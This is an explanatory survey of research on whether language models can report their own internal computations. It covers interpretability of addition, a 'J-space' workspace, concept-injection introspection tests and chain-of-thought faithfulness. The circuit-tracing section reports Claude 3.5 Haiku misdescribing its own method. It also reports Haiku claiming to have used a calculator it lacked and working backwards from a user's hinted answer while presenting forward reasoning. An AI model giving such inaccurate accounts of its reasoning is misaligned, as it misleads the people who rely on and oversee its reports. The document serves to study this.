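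Atkinson and colleagues then switched off the adapter's layers in sequence to find out where the model stored its preferences. The preferences were five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. The researchers suggest that the model already has some machinery for putting information into words, which can only use preferences that appear early enough in the forward pass.

To test this, they retrained a 14-billion-weight model, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The model then reported its preferences much more accurately than when every layer could change. Changing only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights.

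Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

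To test whether the shared parts mattered, the researchers switched on only the parts that contributed most to one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence against at least the simplest form of causal bypassing, in which training teaches the choices and the reports separately.

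Even the accurate models may not have been observing how they chose, since a model could look up what Macbeth likes whenever it needs to choose or report. The similarity scores also overlapped too much to classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for unrelated reasons. The long delay before reports became accurate may be specific to Qwen3, since a Gemma 4 model of similar size either learned to report as it learned to choose or did not learn to report at all.

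Where in the model the learning happens seems to matter for arithmetic rules too. When Wang and colleagues trained all the layers of Gemma 3 12B on examples of functions such as 3x + 2, it could hardly ever state the function. When they trained only one early layer, it often could. They suspect that this kept the model from fitting the training examples too narrowly, which was also a problem in the table task. Whatever the reason, a fairly small model could state an arithmetic rule it had learned only from examples, so the failures on the table task may have had more to do with how the models were trained than with the kind of rule.

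## What do a model's circuits show when set beside its own account?

Researchers chose the rules in the lizard and condo experiments, but they can only discover how a language model adds by examining its activations. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added two numbers, and also asked the model how it had got the answer.

### Tracing a computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding out which.

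A model's neurons are small units inside each layer that become more or less active as the model reads. They are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' combined output with a different set of units, called features. Haiku's version has 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active at a typical token. Because so few are active at once, many are easy to interpret. One may respond to text about Texas, and another may become active just before the name of a capital.

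Putting the features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model. For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = activation of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. Most of its points are features, and its arrows show what each point contributes to others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential features and group similar ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

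The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and Haiku wrote "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

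### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 looks quite different. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with last digits, where a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths run in parallel and then combine, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

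The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though neither makes 5. Those two pairs contain the same four inputs as the first two, so their totals can't both be too low. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can represent their sum.

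Haiku also uses the table entry outside arithmetic problems. The same feature became active when Haiku was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly found that language models use a shared set of neurons for sums written as symbols, word problems and computer code.

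Suppressing features gave results that mostly fit the graph. Without the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Without the features for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the effects are not exact. The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because adding 39 and 59 in columns gives 98.

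A better test was to suppress the table entry for 6 and 9. Haiku's answers then spread over only about five numbers, presumably because the estimate of size was still working. A person adding in columns who lost the sum of the last digits would also lose the carry, so their answer could fall anywhere in the eighties or nineties.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word. After it answered 95, they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, and it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too, in case the new wording had changed the method, and found the same features as before.

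### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 as a step in a longer problem. The graph showed that it found this by calculating the square root of 64, so the written step matched a real computation.

In the other two, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate, at least not directly. It once wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues note that the guess may still have drawn on knowledge the graph missed, such as the fact that cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

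The other time, the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. Since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number came from features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5, and suppressing those features moved Haiku away from 0.8. Its chain of thought presented the calculation in reverse, as if the cosine had led to the 4. The real cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so a reader who checked this step only roughly might have accepted 0.8.

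Lindsey and colleagues also changed the answer that the user suggested. Haiku's reasoning always ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but it always reached the correct answer in the square-root problem, despite some second-guessing. This test alone would have exposed the hint's influence, but the graph also showed that Haiku worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would fit. The graph could not show why Haiku relied on the hint.

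The researchers chose these problems with a good idea of what they would find. The examples show that a chain of thought can misrepresent a model's computation, but not how often it does.

### Other accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition inside language models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99, and found that the models represent a number somewhat like a set of dials. To add 36 and 59, a dial with ten positions starts at 6 and turns nine places to 5, which is the last digit of the answer. A dial with a hundred positions starts at 36 and turns 59 places to 95.

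The models' activations seem to contain dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, along with a straight line for the number's size. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark write the representation of a number *a* as:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of weights fitted to the model, and the brackets contain nine values, one for the line and two for each dial. In GPT-J, patching in only the part of the activations that these nine values describe had at best 86 per cent of the effect of patching in the full activations. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the operation that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into one for 95, and they accept that the dials may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

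Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one test they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which makes 578, but replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Across 200 additions, such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds.

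Baeumel and colleagues also copied in units digits that should have produced a carry. If the units group handled carrying, the tens digit should also have gone up by one, but the model mostly shifted towards answers with the tens digit unchanged. They concluded that the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

In *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), probes trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct could detect with almost perfect accuracy, by layer 19 of 32, whether each column produced a carry. But the whole sum became readable at about the same depth, so the model may not need the carry to find the sum. Yan cautions that these results do not show the model following the human procedure.

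Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that carrying can be a matter of degree. Their model, Qwen3-4B, writes an answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential":

carry potential = sum of the next column / 10 + sum of the one after / 100 + ...

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which together make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. This is the carry potential for the hundreds column, and rounding it down gives the correct carry of 1. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its activations varied smoothly with the carry potential. Its mistakes clustered where the potential was close to a whole number, as one would expect if the model was rounding a slightly inaccurate estimate.

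These accounts overlap despite their different names. Ameisen and colleagues think that the helix and their own features largely describe the same method, in which some parts track the last digit and others the rough size. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models add with a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when the result is between 200 and 290. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in their hundreds group and one for even results in their units group. Such heuristics may therefore be parts of a more organised procedure, though Baeumel and colleagues inspected only a small sample of neurons.

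Some of the findings also conflict. Three of the teams studied close relatives of the same Llama model, yet it is not obvious how a tens group that works independently of the units would fit with a dial that represents the whole number. The tasks differed too. Kantamneni and Tegmark used two-digit numbers, while most of Baeumel and colleagues' experiments used three-digit sums with no carrying.

### Is the model wrong about itself?

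Haiku may have been explaining how to do the sum rather than describing its own computation, since "How did you get that?" can mean either. A person who remembered that 36 + 59 is 95 might also answer by showing the working. Haiku's reply is correct as an explanation of the arithmetic, but it uses the words "I added" and "carried", so a user could reasonably take it as a report of what happened. Lindsey and colleagues give only this one exchange, and it would be useful to know whether Haiku answers differently when asked explicitly about its internal computation.

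A description can also be true at one level of detail and false at another. A computer that adds 36 and 59 in binary does carry a 1, but the carry goes from the thirty-twos column to the sixty-fours, so "I carried the 1 to the tens" would be false.

Something similar may be true of Haiku. Any system that answers 95 rather than 85 must somehow take into account that 6 and 9 make more than 10. In Haiku the estimate of size does this, since 95 is closer to 92 than 85 is. We could call that carrying in a loose sense, but then the explanation would be true of anything that adds correctly, and we would learn nothing about Haiku from it. Haiku also gave a sequence of steps, and the graph supports only part of it. The graph shows Haiku combining the 6 and the 9, but no separate step in which it added 3, 5 and a carried 1.

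The graph might have missed that step. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The features never reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so the researchers fill the gap with correction terms that they can't interpret. They also take as given which earlier words the model draws information from, without explaining why it draws on those words. The labels given to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5 in general, but it was specific to 6 and 9.

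Independent tests of the method have given mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2. Other researchers had already studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Goodfire's graph contained relevant features, but one of the most influential favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

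Haiku might therefore have a carrying mechanism that nobody has found. Even then, its explanation would be incomplete, and so unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' standard, because it leaves out the estimate of size, which the suppression tests suggest helped determine the answer.

While researchers disagree about how a model adds, they also can't judge every detail of its explanation right or wrong. But they can reject an explanation that conflicts with all the plausible accounts, and none of the studies described here found a large language model working through the columns from right to left. However, Yan cites work by Kruthoff that found column sums and carries in different layers of Llama models. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) also reports that a small model trained on multiplication learned to represent the carry explicitly when its numbers were suitably formatted.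 So "I carried the 1" might be reasonably accurate for some models and not for others.

Researchers could test models' explanations of how they add without working out how any one model does it. They could find models that respond differently to the same changes in their activations, and ask each how it added. If all the models described carrying the 1, their explanations would not depend on the methods they used.

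### Why the skill and the explanation come apart

Children usually learn to carry in addition by hearing the rule and then practising it, so the skill develops from the explanation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such connections let us infer one of a person's abilities from another. If someone can explain a method well, we can usually assume that they can use it. The inference is riskier for language models, because many mechanisms work in parallel and different ones may produce the explanation and the answer.

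Training gives a model no direct reason to explain addition the way it computes it. Some training texts, such as tables, invoices and lists of references, contain the results of sums. Predicting these requires the right number, so training strengthens whatever internal arrangement produces it. Other texts, such as textbooks and homework help, explain how to add, and predicting them requires writing that one carries the 1. Both kinds of text adjust the same weights, but training involves no comparison between the explanation and the computation. A model that wrote instead about estimating the size of the sum and looking up its last digit would be worse at predicting a textbook.

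Lindsey and colleagues give much the same reason for Haiku's answer, but they did not test it. They traced how Haiku produced the 95, but not how it produced its explanation about carrying. A model can also learn two things from different texts without keeping them apart. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, the largest model was trained only on choices, yet it came to use some of the same parts for choosing and for reporting its preferences.

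Models trained since March 2025 may have had descriptions of Haiku's method in their training data. If one of them explained that it estimates the size of a sum and works out the last digit separately, that explanation could come from Anthropic's paper, just as Haiku's could have come from a textbook.

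## Which of a model's internal states can it report?

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can say that she has just reached 315, but not how she remembered that 7 times 5 is 35. Language models may also be able to report some of their internal states but not others. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but it might still report other parts of its computation correctly.

Some researchers have looked for activations in a model that can affect what it says. Others have planted something in the activations and asked the model whether it noticed.

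### Finding the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding activations that make a model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

If we slightly change one activation in a middle layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations. It can also affect that layer at later tokens. Small changes have roughly proportional effects, so a grid of numbers called a Jacobian can record how much each activation in the middle layer affects each one in the final layer.

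A grid calculated from a single text would partly reflect what the model happens to be doing in that text. To find its general tendencies, Gurnee and colleagues average the grids from 1,000 texts, including the effects on later tokens:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

They then multiply by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

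word scores = W × J × activations

(This leaves out a rescaling step.) The highest-scoring words are those the activations would tend to make the model say if the occasion arose. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the highest-scoring words in the middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The calculation also gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the researchers can swap one word for another inside the model. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered 6 instead of 8.

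Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these patterns can account for. Typically about 25 patterns are active at a time, and they explain no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The method produces little interpretable output in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly predicts the next word.

### Testing five properties

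The researchers took five properties from studies of what people can consciously access. People can report this information, deliberately call it to mind, reason with it and use it for many different tasks. It makes up only a small part of what the brain is processing.

To test reporting, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The researchers also built patterns for concepts without using the lens and split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

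This result is not very surprising, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on words. The other tests could more easily have failed.

In one experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space as it copied. Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less often than concepts it was told to think about, but more often than concepts that were not mentioned.

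The spider question tests reasoning because the model needs an intermediate step that it never writes. On 50 such questions, when the step was swapped for a random alternative, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the alternative 70 per cent of the time. The J-space part of a pattern again had far more effect than the rest.

Results for flexible use were more mixed. Replacing the model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if all three draw on the same pattern. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its patterns for them may not match the ones the lens finds.

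To show that the J-space is selective, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the J-space during all these tasks, so finding a word there does not prove that the model is using it.

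### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5 got almost no two-step questions right, and its analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, find facts in a passage and tell positive reviews from negative ones about as well as before. It also remained just as good at judging whether sentences were acceptable English, which native speakers can also do without being able to explain why.

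The model lost much less of its ability to solve school maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

### Is this the difference between tacit and explicit?

When a passage needs an adjective next, a model usually supplies one. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of such a passage. It answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-space while it read the passage. When they asked instead what part of speech would come next, "adjective" or a related word appeared there at three points in the same passage, and the model answered correctly. They found a similar difference with the past tense.

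The model also tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place. While it continued one passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear there. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

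The same kind of information can therefore guide what a model writes without being in a form the model can report, but can take that form when a question requires it. This is the closest thing so far to a mechanical version of the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

But the model could give the line length when asked, whereas asking does not bring out a tacit rule. An English speaker can notice the z sound in *dogs* once someone points it out, but she still can't state the rule that produces it. Knowing that the next word should be an adjective is also different from knowing the rule that makes it so. The experiments on adjectives and tense tested only labels such as "adjective".

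A rule would also be hard to find with the lens. In its basic form, the lens covers only single-token words, and it lists them without showing how they are related. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, without the connection between them that a rule would have to include.

When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, from earlier to later layers. Someone thinking aloud could report the same numbers. But these numbers don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, which is the kind of step Haiku misdescribed.

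It is also unclear whether the label a model reports comes from the same information that guides its writing. When asked for a word's part of speech, the model might analyse the passage again, as a linguist would. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever a model can do without the J-space, but that would make it true by definition that automatic processing happens outside it.

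### How similar is it to the brain?

The five properties come from global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work without our awareness, and we can report a piece of information once it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes J-space patterns as similarly well connected. In some parts of the network, they have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

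In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery a landmark. They compare the model's false account of addition to choice blindness in people, but caution that evidence for such a gap between the J-space and the model's real processing is still limited. They exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while writing the commentary, and the team ran new experiments in response to some of their reservations.

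One reservation was that information enters the human workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. To test whether the model works similarly, the team blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". Early layers reflected the blend, but just over a third of the way through the model, the activations had mostly settled on one country or the other.

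Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Further tests showed that many of the 25 were closely related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Another difference is that Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that the brain has neurons dedicated to the workspace, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model is doing. Brain activity can also circulate for as long as a person holds a thought, but a forward pass runs once from the first layer to the last. A model can partly make up for this by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. This probably matters more for its sense of self than for whether it can report an intermediate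 result.

They also suggested tests that ask for deliberate control. One passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. In those layers, the pattern seems to matter more for avoiding an answer than for giving it.

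### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether models can notice a change to their activations. To make a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

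At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from noticing that it was writing about bread. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect one.

Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

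- *Accuracy*: the model describes its internal state correctly.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate, but its statement is not grounded.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the model. If a model notices that it keeps writing about bread and concludes that bread is on its mind, it fails this criterion.
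- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before or while describing it. A tendency to write "love" after "I am thinking about" would not be enough.

Because of the last criterion, the question asks whether there is an injected thought. An injected bread pattern makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the answer "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

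Even in successful trials, the evidence supports only the detection and the name of the concept. Opus 4.1 may have been confabulating when it added that a thought stood out unnaturally.

Another experiment resembles tests of choice blindness. Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the activation pattern for "bread" earlier, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Its answers evidently depended on its earlier activations and not just the text, so changing those activations could fool it.

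### Do models know what they have detected?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. At each model's best layer, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per cent, not counting incoherent replies. But neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer.

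When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. The wrong answers were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts and tended to be common, pleasant and concrete things.

Three further experiments suggest that a model correctly identifies an injected concept through a process separate from detecting the injection, which its wrong guesses alone can't show. In one, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand as if the model had said it. This improved Qwen's and Llama's ability to name the concept much more than their ability to detect the injection.

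In another test, the researchers stopped injecting the concept before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected almost as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The injection may therefore produce right answers by gradually steering the reply towards the concept.

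Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models introspect, but detect only that something is unusual and have to guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

Some of the detections may not be genuine. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it could feel hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still count the better settings as evidence of introspection, because Qwen said yes more often when asked about an injection into itself than when asked any of the other questions.

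### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues also object that an injection always makes the model's internal state unusual, so a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting any unusual state, whatever its cause.

The researchers therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when given a choice between an injection, a manipulative prompt and neither, the two models could not reliably tell injections from manipulative prompts. Llama chose "injection" too often and Qwen chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed.

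The models' reports therefore do not specifically track changes to their activations. But Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models can't introspect, since a person might know what is on her mind without knowing what put it there. They also could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Lindsey injected a word while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did much better than chance, so they could separate the sentence from the injected word, but they didn't need to know that someone had injected it.

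Singh and colleagues also re-examined some self-reports that did not involve injections. Ji-An and colleagues had given sentences one of two labels based on a model's activations, shown the model some examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could sense its own activations. But on one version of the task, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. In another version, the labels had originally reflected whether each sentence described something morally wrong. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

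The same problem appeared in a study that asked models to report conflicts between their stored knowledge and the prompt. The input alone was enough to predict the correct answers, so correct answers on these tasks are not evidence of privileged access. This criticism does not apply to concept injection, where the visible text is the same whether or not a thought is injected.

### How a model notices an injection

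In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked inside Gemma 3 27B to see how it detects injected concepts. Many features soon after the injection point became more active as the injection got stronger. The researchers call these features evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections or informal changes of subject.

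Later layers contain "gate" features, which are active when there is no injection and push the model to answer "no". Evidence carriers suppress these gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the model was told to assume that a concept had been injected, its success rate at naming the concept fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

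This could explain how models can detect a thought without identifying its content. A burglar alarm may have a sensor on every window but only one bell, so someone who hears the bell can't tell which window opened.

The results also count against the idea that injected patterns simply push the model towards "yes" along a single direction. If they did, Gemma might detect the pattern made by subtracting concept B from concept A, or the one made by subtracting A from B, but not both. Among concepts that Gemma usually detected, it detected both patterns in 23 per cent of pairs.

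Gemma could not reliably detect injected thoughts before Google trained it to act as an assistant. It reported one in 42 per cent of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

Lederman and Mahowald's result need not be a permanent limit, because models may be able to detect and name injected concepts better than they usually do. Suppressing the activations involved in refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. Adding one trained pattern to its activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Macar and colleagues think the pattern mainly makes the model more assertive about what it already detects. They also describe work by Rivera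 and Africa, who fine-tuned models to recognise injections and got one to name 71 per cent of concepts it had not seen in training.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the heads in the workspace layers seem to specialise in carrying J-space patterns. When they switched those heads off, Sonnet 4.5 reported the injected concept in 9 per cent of trials instead of 54 per cent, although its next-word predictions hardly changed.

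None of this fully answers Singh and colleagues, because a system that detects anything unusual might also use evidence carriers and gates. It would help to know whether telling Gemma it is obsessed with bread suppresses the same gates as injecting the bread pattern.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 3 32B could tell which of nine sentences the researchers had altered in its internal representations. At different stages of training, they compared the model's answers with those of a probe that read its activations. After 8.4 billion tokens, very early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, no better than guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time.

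So the information was present long before the model could report it. Even when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task by learning to report an easily found signal, without any general ability to examine its own computation.

OLMo learned to locate the altered sentence without any training as an assistant. This doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, because choosing among nine sentences is a different task from deciding whether an injection has occurred. OLMo's accuracy fell to 38 per cent when the researchers altered a slightly later layer, so a poor result in one setting may be weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

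### When does a report count as introspection?

Researchers broadly agree that some models can detect that a concept has been injected more often than they raise false alarms, and that their answers depend on their activations. They also agree that models are less reliable at naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald call this introspection, while Singh and colleagues say it isn't enough to count as introspection.

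A correctly detected injection counts as introspection in the broad sense, since the report depends on the internal state.

Song and colleagues, who found no privileged access in models' judgments about grammar, also require the model to beat an outsider who uses no more computation than it does. An outsider who sees only the text before the model replies cannot detect an injection. But Rubin and colleagues' probe, which could read the activations and had learned from 288 labelled examples, beat the model with very little computation. Whether the model meets the requirement therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to see and learn.

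For introspection, Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its states as its own. They compare such a model to a program that can retrieve a description of the values in its memory rather than just use them. A model that judges whether a review is positive also relies on its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. To show that a model meets Singh and colleagues' standard, we would need evidence about how it produces its reports, which the circuit in Gemma does not yet provide.

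Some philosophers doubt that even people learn their own attitudes by looking inward. Some think people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. Others think that someone decides whether she believes it will rain by thinking about the weather. Singh and colleagues question only the claim that models can inspect their activations, and do not dispute that models could know themselves in ways like these.

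For tacit rules, the choice of definition matters less than what the models were asked to detect. An injected pattern is strong and out of place, so a system that responds to anything unusual can detect it. The activations used to select an s or z sound, or to add 6 and 9, are part of the model's normal work, so such a system would have nothing unusual to respond to.

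## Does a written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after answering 95, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a model multiplying 17 by 45 can write "7 × 45 = 315" and use the 315 in its next line.

A written chain of thought looks like thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered better evidence than a later explanation. But a person thinking aloud usually has an intermediate result in mind before saying it and could carry on in silence. A model may need to write the result down, because each token comes from a forward pass with a fixed number of layers, and a long calculation may not fit into one pass. Later passes can then start from the written result.

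But the model doesn't have to use what it has written. Every pass can also draw on the original question, so the model may get the answer directly from the question, without using the chain. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3, where a model might write out a long division although it retrieved the answer, 8, from memory. Even if writing a chain improves a model's answers, that doesn't prove the model uses the chain's content. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

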